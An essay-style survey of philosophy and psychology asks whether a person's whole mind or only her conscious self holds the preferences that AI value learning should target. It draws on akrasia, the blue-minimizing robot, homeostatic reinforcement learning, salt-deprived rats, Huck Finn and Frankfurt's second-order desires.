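# Whole person or conscious self: which one optimises for human values?

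## What the question asks

People often sincerely say they want one thing and then do another. A student says she wants to spend the evening studying, and means it, but reads Reddit instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and have argued about it since Socrates denied that it could happen. It also raises the question of whether the whole student does the wanting, including the part of her that browses, or only her conscious part, which would like to stop, while the rest of her mind gets in the way. Anyone who tries to help her has to take some position on this, including people who want to build AI systems to help her.

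### Two theories of the wasted evening

In the 2009 LessWrong forum post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, the blogger Scott Alexander described two readings of a person who says she wants to study but browses instead. On what he called the naive theory, she really wants to study, but some force from her unconscious mind takes control of her actions. On the cynical theory, she really wants to browse, and her talk of studying is for show.

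He took the cynical theory largely from the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that most talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, people's habit of giving whatever answer makes them look good. Caplan's example is a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking. Even if the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family, he still benefits from calling himself a fool in public, because people will then give him some pity instead of horrified looks, and he can keep drinking either way.

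Alexander once found this plausible, but changed his mind after asking which part of the drunk, or the student, prefers the disreputable option. It doesn't seem to be the conscious mind. When he procrastinated, he never caught himself planning to pass for a keen student while secretly enjoying Reddit. He had also tried anti-procrastination techniques without telling anyone, which suggests he wasn't trying to impress anyone. Dieters don't generally eat cupcakes when they're alone, or they feel guilty if they do. He concedes in a footnote that he could be making all this up to look good, so the argument works only on readers who know the experience themselves. The cynic therefore has to argue that the student has fooled herself rather than lied, since people who believe their own signals send them more convincingly.

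After that retreat, Alexander argued, the two theories agree on the facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what she says and the unconscious mind determines what she does. The naive theorist complains that the unconscious keeps hijacking her actions, while the cynic complains that the conscious mind keeps hijacking her thoughts. They disagree only about which preference to call real. Economists tend to favour her revealed preference, which an observer infers from her choices, over her stated preference, which she reports. Alexander noticed that calling a preference "revealed" already favours it, because the word implies that her choices show what she really wants.

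This is mostly right, but it slightly overstates the equivalence. In Caplan's account, the drunk knows what he prefers and hides it, which is a different factual claim from self-deception. A cynic who explains the student's wish as a signal should also expect the wish to fade where nobody's approval was ever at stake, which the naive theorist has no reason to expect. Alexander had called the self-deception story a classic finding of evolutionary psychology, and one commenter objected that it was only a hypothesis with very little evidence. That objection weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the argument depends on the student being sincere, not on how she became sincere.

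The choice of label matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Alexander's example is a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. The tax helps her if her stated wish is the real one, but if she really wants the SUV, the tax is a penalty she has talked herself into supporting. Alexander sided with the conscious mind because, in his view, only it is potentially rational, moral and capable of experience.

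### Optimisers and behaviour-executors

Calling a preference real suggests that something in the student is aiming at something. An optimiser is a system that steers outcomes towards a target and keeps doing so when circumstances change. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint more carefully defined an optimising system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. This doesn't require a mind, and a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl seems to qualify. Flint also treated the engine that does the optimising and the material it works on as one system. We can therefore use his definition to describe a person's evening as drifting reliably towards Reddit, but not to identify which part of her is responsible.

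A behaviour-executor, by contrast, runs fixed responses that may look goal-directed but don't pursue a goal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), another of Alexander's posts, gives the standard illustration. The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera around, and fires at any part of the image where the blue reading passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that its purpose is to destroy blue objects.

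Each time the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it starts shooting yellow objects. It doesn't try to stop anyone fitting the lens or correct for it afterwards.

Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence that can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. The module might well conclude that it is on a holy quest against blue. Once the lens is on, it would watch in shame as its own laser burned yellow things, and wonder why it could no longer find the will to do what it cared about. Alexander means the module to resemble the student. He thinks the mistake began with the name "blue-minimizing robot", which attributes the Department's goal to a robot that has only a program.

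One commenter disagreed, drawing on control theory, the engineering study of systems that hold some quantity at a set level. He argued that the robot does have a goal. In its normal surroundings it acts to keep the number of blue objects at zero, much as a thermostat acts to keep a room warm, and it is still a control system even if it can't handle some disturbances. Alexander answered that a robot with a real goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to set it making cars, because the hacker's success would mean more live terrorists. The blue robot would not resist. Forecasts based on its supposed goal would therefore differ from forecasts based on its program, so Alexander held that the goal is not just another name for the program.

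The two of them were partly arguing about how much a system must withstand to count as an optimiser. The robot copes with blue objects turning up in new places but not with a lens. The robot's history also complicates the question. In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong asked what we'd say if the robot had learned its habits from rewards for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a badly designed blue-minimiser.

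How an observer picks the goal is also a problem, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates with a mouse. Suppose a system counts as pursuing a goal whenever it does as well at it as a system of its kind could. A mouse in a grid with no cheese then counts as seeking cheese however it wanders, because no route would have led it to any. An observer can rule out goals that the mouse has no power to affect, but the paper argues that whether the mouse counts as pursuing a goal still depends on the observer's ontology, meaning the things and categories the observer uses to describe the world.

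So there's no simple way to tell what the student is optimising for. If the router fails at nine and she drifts back to the textbook, her browsing looks like the laser, a response to a cue with no target. If she digs out her phone and sets up a hotspot, something in her is steering towards Reddit, or perhaps towards relief from the textbook, and which of those an observer sees depends on which goals they thought to look for. The same test applies to studying. If she finds the library shut and walks to a café with her notes, she is steering then too, and she may well do both in the same week.

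### Three questions under one name

"Which part of her is the true optimiser?" combines at least three questions. The causal question is what produces the action. The evaluative question is where, if anywhere, something ranks outcomes as better and worse. The ethical question is whose ranking ought to count.

For the robot, these questions have different answers. The program and the camera reading cause the shot. The officials who ordered the robot preferred a world with less blue, but nothing inside the robot ranks worlds that way. An engineer repairing it would presumably consult those officials, though people in blue uniforms, as possible targets, might also want a say.

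The questions are much easier to confuse in the student's case. Someone who learns that unconscious processes drive most of her behaviour may conclude that browsing is what she really wants, but this moves from a claim about cause to a claim about authority, which needs a separate argument. The confusion can also run in the other direction. Someone who thinks that her considered judgement deserves respect may conclude that it is the only thing in her that evaluates anything, which is a claim about how minds work and could be false. Once Alexander's naive and cynical theorists agree on the facts, their remaining disagreement is almost entirely about authority.

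Finding a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what an agent wants either. In the discussion of the robot, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a version that plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that its shots will turn blue cells some other colour, and scores every blue cell as a loss. This robot ranks outcomes, but the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it's unclear what the robot wants. Another commenter replied that nobody, including the robot, needs to care, and that people differ because we can ask them. He said that if he were asked what he really wanted under some strange new picture of the world, he would admit he had only guesses and defer to a smarter version of himself. That may be a good answer about who has the authority to say what he wants, but it doesn't show that the part of him that gave it produces his everyday behaviour.

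### Three things "conscious self" can mean

In the comments on his 2009 post, Alexander defined his conscious self as the part of his mind that creates his verbal stream of thought and controls what he believes he would do with infinite willpower. A few lines later he used "I" for the locus of his experiences, treating the two as the same thing, though they may be different.

The subject of experience is whatever feels the dullness of the chapter and the small lift of a new thread as the evening passes. The global workspace is a proposed arrangement in the brain in which conscious contents are those available to many processes at once, so that the student can talk about them, remember them and plan around them. The reflecting planner forms intentions that reach past tonight, and approves or disapproves of her urges. Alexander came close to making these distinctions in a later post, *Willpower,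 Human and Machine*. He tried out the idea that "I" am the planning module of my mind, fighting instincts that work at a lower level of abstraction, but observed that this isn't quite the same as being the global workspace. The "I" of conscious access can feel the desire to binge on Doritos while the "I" of willpower is trying not to.

As with the Doritos, the student feels the pull of the next Reddit thread and can report it, so the pull is conscious both as experience and as workspace content. Only the planner opposes it. If the conscious self alone evaluates her evening, the verdict therefore depends on what "conscious self" means. If it means the planner, she should have studied. If it means the subject of experience, the verdict depends on how the browsing felt and how studying would have felt, and browsing could conceivably win. If it means whatever occupies the workspace, the craving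 and the resolution may each occupy it in turn, so there might be no steady verdict.

### Why AI researchers ask

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, or what is good for them. Nobody can solve it by writing out the right behaviour in advance. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs to list. One response is value learning, in which the system infers what people want from their behaviour, their words or other evidence. Somebody then has to decide what counts as evidence and what it is evidence of. The student's browsing history and her stated plans support different conclusions about her, and her mood at ten o'clock may conflict with her regret the next morning.

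Jan Kulveit generalised this difficulty in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). In the usual picture, an AI system, A, should do what a human system, H, wants. Kulveit sketches H as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and some mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What H wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, which for the student is Reddit. It could also mean what the parts want, which is Reddit and a degree, or what a better mechanism would produce, one that leaves no way to give any part more without giving another less. Kulveit also suggests taking whatever definition of alignment a proposal relies on and asking whether H is aligned with H. He thinks the answer is unclear or no for most proposals.

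Letting the system ask her already favours one candidate, because the answer comes from the part of her that talks, and whether that part represents the rest of her is what is in dispute. Armstrong's post describes a robot that asks in a similar way. It notices that the blue things it destroys are mostly cancer cells stained with dye, suspects that its reward was only a rough stand-in for destroying cancer, and checks with its programmers. Kulveit warns that designers who have no explicit account of how their system handles a divided person can end up with almost any result.

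### The two main views

On the whole-person view, the optimiser is the entire person, conscious and unconscious, and her aims change over time. On this view, the student who planned her evening and then spent it on Reddit is a single agent whose aims changed.

On the conscious-self view, a person truly evaluates outcomes only in conscious experience or conscious reflection. The rest of her mind influences what she does, sometimes decisively, without ranking outcomes.

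## The case for the whole person

A hot bath is more appealing to someone who is cold, and soup is more appealing to someone who is hungry. Psychologists call this alliesthesia. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, it can make even seawater taste good to someone who is short of sodium. People see a diner who orders soup when hungry and refuses it when full as one person whose wants have changed, not as a real self overpowered by hunger. Defenders of the whole-person view see the student who plans to study and ends up on Reddit in much the same way.

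### Study at noon, Reddit at night

On this view, the person picks at each moment the option x that maximises U(x; s). U is a state-dependent utility function, meaning that the score it gives each option depends on her current state, s, which includes how tired, hungry or lonely she is.

Suppose that only the student's tiredness varies, that f measures it on a scale from 0 to 10, and that her scores are

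$$U(\text{study}; f) = 10 - 2f, \qquad U(\text{Reddit}; f) = 3 + f.$$

At noon she is fresh, with f at 1, so studying scores 8 and Reddit scores 4. By ten at night f has reached 5, studying has fallen to 0 and Reddit has risen to 8. She switches when f passes about 2.3, where the two scores are equal. She needn't have made a mistake at either time, because both times she knows the date of the exam, how dull the chapter is and how she'll feel tomorrow, and takes the option with the higher score.

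So far this is no more troubling than drinking coffee at breakfast but not at bedtime. The coffee drinker doesn't reproach herself, because at breakfast she doesn't want to be drinking coffee at midnight. The student, however, does want at noon to study tonight. For her noon and evening preferences to conflict, her state at noon must also affect how she ranks tonight's options. She may know she'll be tired tonight, but care little about the relief of browsing because she isn't tired now. Then at noon she scores tonight's studying at 8 and tonight's browsing at 4, but at ten she scores them at 0 and 8. She has a reason at noon to install a website blocker and a reason at ten to get round it. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, could produce a similar reversal. On the whole-person view both rankings are hers, and the noon one doesn't get extra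 authority just because she makes plans at noon.

Her aims have shifted only in a weak sense, because the function is the same at noon and at night, and sleep will restore the noon ranking. Another student loses interest in her degree in March, so the 10 in her formula drops to 2. Even when she's fresh, with f at 1, she scores studying at 0 and Reddit at 4, and sleep won't help. Anyone who saw the two students only late in the evening couldn't tell them apart, but they probably need different help. The tired student might start earlier in the day, while the one who has lost interest might want to talk to somebody about leaving.

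The distinction between a fixed function with changing inputs and a function that changes depends on what may count as an input. If s can include "still cares about the degree", then the disenchanted student has a fixed function too. There's probably no sharp line between the two cases. The distinction is most useful when s contains only things that someone could measure or alter without first looking at what the student chose, such as hours of sleep.

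### Many wants and one set point

State-dependent utility describes a pattern without explaining why a creature would have it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offered an explanation based on the body. In reinforcement learning, a creature learns from reward which actions to take, and theorists usually take the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin instead defined reward as movement towards the body's set points, the levels around which it regulates temperature, glucose, water and so on.

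If $h_{i,t}$ is the level of the i-th variable at time t, and $h_i^*$ is its set point, then the animal's drive is its overall distance from where its body should be:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| h_i^* - h_{i,t} \right|^n}$$

The numbers m and n control how steeply drive rises as the body gets further from its set points. If the animal eats or drinks something that changes its body by $K_t$, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

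$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2. If thirst is the animal's only need, its drive is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 5 units short of water has a drive of 25. A drink that supplies 2 units reduces the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 16. The same drink gives a reward of 4 to an animal that is only 2 units short, and −4 to one that isn't thirsty, because it pushes that animal past its set point. The reward also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal that is 2 units short of water is also 5 units short of food, the drink gives a reward of only about 0.3, since hunger dominates its overall drive. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this property because strong needs, such as hunger, do seem to crowd out weaker ones, such as the wish to play chess.

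They then proved that, as long as the animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most discounted reward also keeps its discounted deviations from the set points smallest. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall. An animal that nearly died of thirst would then earn as much reward as one that stayed comfortable, if both started and ended in the same state. Discounting gives the animal a reason to get relief early and put off harm.

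This helps the whole-person view because it shows how wants can change all day while the aim stays the same. An animal might look for water in the morning, food at noon and shade in the afternoon, and be after stability the whole time. It can also act before something goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin used their model to explain an older experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days as the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Like any good optimiser, the animals were correcting for a disturbance before it arrived, and the explanation doesn't require them to have thought about it.

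The model also allows for mistakes. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates from taste what a drink will do for it, and that the estimate can be wrong. They think this is also why animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories.

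Overeating is harder to explain. To account for it, Keramati and Gutkin added a term T to the reward for very palatable food that doesn't depend on need. In the example above, an animal at its set point loses 4 points by taking in 2 more units. If T is 5 for cake, it eats the cake anyway and ends up above its set point. Keramati and Gutkin call this irrational. A whole-person theorist could reply that the animal wants cake as well as stability, but then stability is no longer the single aim behind its changing wants. If T is instead an error, some of the animal's behaviour doesn't serve its aims. Either way, the result about reward and stability doesn't cover overeating, the behaviour most like the student's.

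The student's degree isn't a bodily set point either. In the model, things like money can acquire value by predicting food or warmth, and perhaps a degree can too. But an evening spent studying contract law is only distantly connected to a need like thirst. Later work has focused more on bodily needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended the approach to eating over long periods, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applied it to the appetite for salt.

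### Rats and the salt lever

Salt is a good test of state-dependent wanting because a laboratory rat has normally never lacked it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with three metal levers. Whenever the first lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever was paired with sugar water, and the third with nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

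After at least fifty such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing. When the researchers later gave them the salt water, the rats mostly licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, which rats do when they like a taste. But they had approached the lever before finding out that they now liked the salt water. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

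These rats can't have learned to want the lever from past rewards, because it had only ever been followed by something disgusting. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain recomputes the pull of a cue each time the animal meets it, by combining what the animal has learned with its present state. Their formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), adds the logarithm of a state factor κ to the learned value. In the state where the learning took place, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and salt hunger raises log κ to 5, the cue's value jumps to 3. Multiplying the learned value by κ couldn't have made it positive, since a positive multiple of −2 is still negative.

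This is a clear example of a fixed function with a changing input. When the researchers changed the input, the rats' response reversed at once, and it partly reversed again when they changed the input back. Brain activity showed a similar pattern. In separate animals, a protein that marks recent neural activity rose most in the reward circuitry when the lever and the deficiency were combined. Deficiency alone raised it less, and in fewer places.

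It's less clear that the rats were optimising for anything, since they were gnawing a piece of metal that gave them no salt. The 2009 paper describes rats in earlier studies that, when short of sodium, drank a bitter or sour liquid because it had once come mixed with salt. In the wild, following a cue usually leads an animal to what the cue signals. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that follow the smell of smoke back to a volcano where they once chewed salty rocks. But a rat nibbling a lever looks a lot like the blue-minimizing robot firing at a hologram.

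Another result doesn't fit easily with a single function U. In earlier experiments, rats that were newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that such actions depend on remembering how good the outcome was, and that these rats remembered salt as bad. If that's right, a rat can be drawn to a cue for salt while the system that plans its actions still treats salt as worthless. A whole-person theorist can reply that U describes only what the rat ends up doing, however its brain arrives at it. That seems fair, but it makes U a summary of behaviour and gives up the idea that one ranking somewhere in the animal produces that behaviour.

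### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers also argue that the rest of the mind sometimes evaluates better than the conscious part does. Their favourite example is the hero of Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that he is stealing Jim from Miss Watson and that stealing is wrong. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he can't bring himself to do it, and concludes that he is weak and bad.

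Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls this inverse akrasia, doing the right thing against one's own best judgement. Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he does it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck was just soft-hearted, in which case he does good more or less by accident. Arpaly prefers a different reading. As Huck spends time with Jim, he keeps noticing that Jim talks, worries and jokes much as he does himself, and he starts treating Jim as a person without ever forming the thought that Jim is one. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim. On this reading, Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in is a response to the fact that Jim is a person. That fact is what makes turning Jim in wrong, so Huck acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one.

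Arpaly also describes a man who reaches the right answer by conscious judgement but deserves no credit for it. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing and believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He follows his conscience, but whether the victim is Jewish is irrelevant to whether killing is wrong. If Arpaly is right about Ron and Huck, conscious approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting for good reasons. She adds a more familiar case, a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his friends.

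*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. But Arpaly needs only that there could be such a boy, and people who behave better than their principles are fairly common. A bigger limitation of the example is that Huck is conscious of Jim. He hears him, enjoys his company and feels terrible at the thought of handing him over. The example therefore counts against identifying the conscious self with the planner who makes resolutions, but a defender who takes the conscious self to be the subject of experience can claim Huck's better side as part of it.

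In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) had earlier used such cases to reject the idea that a person's real self is her reflective reason, or her desires about which desires to have. They held that an action represents a person to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with the rest of her. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep motives, whether it belongs to reason or appetite.

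Suppose the student spends her evenings on woodworking forums, has made furniture since she was twelve, and enrolled in law because her father wanted her to. On this account, her browsing may reflect her better than her study plan does. If instead she has loved law since she was twelve and clicks on whatever Reddit shows her, the plan reflects her better. On the whole-self theory, all her motives count but some count for more, so the theory isn't quite the view that whatever she does is what she wants.

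Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, tests this approach by imagining a Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Most people would blame him. But if the true Huck is the good-hearted boy, as Arpaly and Schroeder say, the betrayal doesn't express his true self, and it's hard to see why he should be blamed. A defender might reply that Huck cares somewhat about property, or about obeying the rules. Rudy-Hiller answers that almost any action can be redescribed so that it expresses something the person cares about. He thinks we should keep judging people by the regard for others their actions show, and stop talking about real selves.

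This seems right as far as blame goes. It is a stronger objection to the idea of a true self hidden in the heart than to the whole-person view, which already counts Huck's bad principles as part of him. But praise and blame don't settle whose wishes a helper should follow. Someone could blame Huck for the betrayal and still think his friendship with Jim was the better guide to what he wanted.

### Choices as evidence

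Economists come to a similar view by a shorter route. People can say whatever they like at no cost, but when they choose something they give up something else, and it's their choices that determine what gets bought and sold. Whatever goes on inside the dieter, she either eats the cupcake or doesn't. Caplan, who doubts that much of the inner conflict is real, has also written that he doesn't experience his own procrastination as akrasia, as Alexander notes in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*

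Caplan cited as evidence the lack of interest in Stickk, a website where people can stake money on keeping their resolutions. He reasoned that if so many people sincerely wanted to change, more of them would sign up. Alexander replied that there's no reason to expect more sign-ups unless the balance of power in the mind is different when someone decides whether to use Stickk. Whatever stops someone from studying could stop them from signing up too.

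But on the state-dependent account, the student at noon scores tonight's studying well above tonight's browsing, so she ought to be willing then to stake some money on studying. Weak demand for such contracts is therefore some evidence against the version of the whole-person view in which her noon state affects her ranking of the evening. The evidence isn't strong, because she may not have heard of the website, or may think, correctly, that at ten o'clock she'd find a way round the contract.

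### Do organs have values?

If the whole person includes more than the conscious mind, it may also include the body. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that people working on AI alignment pay too much attention to what brains want and too little to what bodies want. The body regulates its blood pressure, blood sugar and temperature through mechanisms that people can't observe in themselves and for most of history knew nothing about. Miller suggests that we could treat the levels the body maintains as its revealed preferences.

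The objection is that an organ's function isn't a value. Kidneys filter blood because animals whose kidneys did so left more descendants, and nothing in a kidney ranks a world with clean blood above one without it. When a patient receives somebody else's kidney, her immune system attacks it, as it evolved to do with foreign tissue. Her doctors suppress the attack, and nobody thinks they are overruling part of what she wants. Similarly, a couple using contraception does not wrong their gonads by preventing them from serving their function.

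Homeostasis does make the body full of optimisers, as Miller could point out, but a thermostat also steers towards a target, and we don't treat it as having wishes. His own examples suggest a more modest claim, that an assistant needs to know about a person's body as well as their wishes. He would want a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash to protect his eyes and hands, because he reads and types for a living, whereas a dancer might want it to give more weight to her knees. Her knees matter in this example because of what she does with them. An assistant that knew nothing about knees would serve her badly, but it can know about them without treating them as a second party with wishes of their own.

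In the formula U(x; s), then, most of the body belongs in s. Low blood sugar changes how the student ranks a sandwich and a textbook, but it doesn't rank them itself. Her urge to browse is a better candidate for one of her evaluations, because it favours one option over another.

### Compulsions

Some urges push a person towards an option but still don't seem to express what the person wants. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash her hands until they bleed. Under Alexander's post, one commenter complained that Caplan would call this a preference, since she would stop if somebody held a gun to her head. Another commenter, who also disagreed with Caplan, thought Caplan could reply that she wants to be unusually certain that her hands are clean.

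People with OCD disagreed about whether this fitted their experience. One said that she sometimes had to touch a red dish on her way out of the house, or else feel a nagging fear that her mother would die. She already knew that the dish had no effect on her mother, so touching it didn't make her more certain of anything. Another commenter argued that calling such behaviour a preference just means inventing a utility function to match it, a standard by which a willow prefers to lean the way the wind blows.

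A better reply for the whole-person theorist starts from the anxiety. One commenter explained that people repeat the rituals because they bring relief. If s is a state of severe anxiety, touching the dish may be the best option available, and choosing it needn't be mysterious. She would like to be out of that state, and people with OCD often work hard to get out of it. Another commenter used to worry that he had only imagined locking his door. He started crossing his fingers in an odd pattern while he locked it, and kept them crossed until he could write down the time. Looking at the note later mostly removed the urge to go back and check. He was working around his own compulsion, which a willow cannot do.

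This reply accounts for compulsions, but it also changes the view by giving the person preferences about which states to be in as well as what to do in them. If she would pay to be rid of a state, that seems a good reason not to treat her choices in it as conclusive evidence of what she wants. The student might say the same about being tired.

Compulsion also raises a difficulty about Huck. In Metapsychology's *Unprincipled Virtue*, a review of Arpaly's later book, the reviewer imagines him insisting that he doesn't want to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. Someone with a washing compulsion goes on washing after her hands are clean, so one way to tell whether Huck is acting compulsively is to ask what would change his behaviour. If he learned that Jim would drown unless he called for the slave-catchers, he would presumably call them if he was responding to Jim as a person, but might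 be unable to move if he was acting from compulsion.

### Can shifting aims explain anything?

The commenter's willow points to a more general objection. If a person's aims can change whenever her behaviour does, some set of aims will fit anything she does. She studied because she wanted to study, and a minute later she browsed because by then she wanted to browse. It is simple to prove that such a fit always exists when every moment has its own utility function. Because this kind of account can't be wrong, it tells us nothing about her.

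The general reply is to limit what can shift. The theorist has to say in advance which features of the person's state matter, measure them independently of her choices, and keep U the same while they vary. The view then rules out some behaviour. For example, if tiredness turns the student from her textbook to Reddit, she shouldn't make the same switch on mornings when she has slept well. Robinson and Berridge met this standard with their rats, since they gave the injections the day before they brought out the lever.

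## The case for the conscious self

In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Scott Alexander admitted that his obsessive-compulsive disorder biased him. He sometimes has an unconscious urge to close a door eighty-two times, and if he doesn't, he feels uncomfortable for the rest of the day. He attributed this to miswired circuits in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions, and asked why he should respect those circuits as he respects himself. His other unconscious urges seemed to him more like this one than like anything rational.

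People who side with the conscious self often start from a strong urge like this, for which they can find no good reason, but they draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that only a conscious mind deserves consideration, and others that a desire is a person's own only if she approves of it. Others hold that nothing matters to anyone unless somebody feels it, or that people set their goals in conscious thought. Any of these views could be true while the others are false.

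### Who deserves consideration

Alexander first defended the conscious mind in a single sentence, calling it potentially rational, moral and capable of experience. When critics pressed him, he argued for each point.

He was confident that there are no ghosts, but his unconscious mind would still make him run from a haunted mansion. He knew that the worst a girl could do was say no, but something held him back from asking her out. He guessed that the unconscious was following old directives, such as avoiding danger and protecting status, and was too dumb to notice where they no longer applied. It also led him to value a photogenic American's life above a starving Ethiopian's, and one particular person's life above fifty statistical ones. He wouldn't respect that morality in somebody else, so he didn't respect it in himself. He also argued that anything he experienced would by definition belong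 to his conscious mind, so the unconscious had no more awareness than a rock, unless there was a second person in his head.

The first two arguments rest on examples, and there are counterexamples, such as Huck Finn, whose conscious morality was worse than his reluctance to betray Jim. One critic complained that Alexander's only evidence that his conscious mind was superior was his conscious mind's opinion. Alexander replied that anyone could dismiss any view that way, including the view that evolution is better supported than creationism. His reply is a fair defence of having opinions, but biologists can point to fossils. It is harder to find evidence about which part of a mind has the better values without already assuming one part's values.

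Other commenters thought Alexander was underrating the unconscious. People can read the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs without being able to explain how they do it. Alexander agreed that the unconscious is skilled, and added chess and grammar as examples, but he didn't think skill entitled anything to moral consideration, since honeybees do complicated things too. If he installed a program on his laptop that detected beautiful women nearby and told him to mate with them, he would feel no obligation to obey it, and he saw no reason to treat a similar program in his brain differently.

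The economist Robin Hanson objected that Alexander had misremembered his position, and said he had never argued that the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He wanted the conflicting parts of a person to compromise, and had recently argued for this at a meetup where everyone he spoke to preferred vigilant internal war. *a candid understanding of the human mind* similarly describes the mind as a continuing negotiation among many motives, including compassion, curiosity and the desire for a good reputation.

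There's also a practical case for listening to the unconscious, which holds even if the unconscious has no moral standing. One commenter compared the conscious mind to a customer who gives a programmer a list of features without explaining what they're for. The student says she wants to stop browsing, but browsing may be giving her something she does want, such as rest or company. If she never finds out what it is, she'll keep getting it in a bad way.

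Alexander returned to the dispute in 2011 with a different argument, that a compromise requires a party that can keep it. Suppose we offered tornadoes fake villages to destroy in return for leaving the real ones alone. The deal would benefit both sides if tornadoes wanted to destroy villages, but they don't want anything and wouldn't keep to it. He thought the unconscious was similar, because it seeks reward and avoids punishment regardless of any deal people think they have made with it, and so has tendencies but no preferences.

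He still didn't recommend suppressing every urge. Foresters let some small fires burn because putting out every fire leaves more fuel for the next one, not because they feel they owe the fire anything. The student might likewise allow herself an hour of Reddit to keep the urge from building up. Hanson and Alexander could then plan the same evening for her and disagree only about whether cancelling the hour would be unfair to part of her.

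The comparison with tornadoes is too strong. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants heroin will invent new ways of getting it, rather than only repeat what has worked before. Another avoided trying anti-procrastination techniques because he was afraid they might work. Alexander conceded that his model was too simplistic. He also agreed that he should have distinguished desires by whether a person accepts them as her own (ego-syntonic) or finds them alien (ego-dystonic), rather than by whether they are conscious.

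This second concession changes his view considerably. A craving for heroin is intensely conscious, so if it has no claim on the person, the reason can't be that she is unaware of it.

Alexander's original claim answers the ethical question of whose ranking ought to count. The claim about tendencies answers the evaluative question, and resourceful cravings are already evidence against it. To undermine the ethical claim, someone would have to show that the student's head contains experiences that aren't hers. Alexander accepted this, and said that if he had multiple personalities, he would be prepared to respect and cooperate with the others.

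### Approving of one's own desires

In the same discussion, Alexander borrowed a distinction from Patri Friedman between wanting something and wanting to want it. Nobody forces the student to open Reddit, so in one sense she wants to, but she may wish she didn't want to.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of what makes someone a person on the distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. He was especially interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients. This is a second-order desire, but it isn't a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the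 drug.

Frankfurt compared three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, and he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug isn't his own. The willing addict approves of his craving. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if he ever felt moved to abstain, he would do whatever was necessary to get his desire for the drug back. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins, so he isn't a person in Frankfurt's sense.

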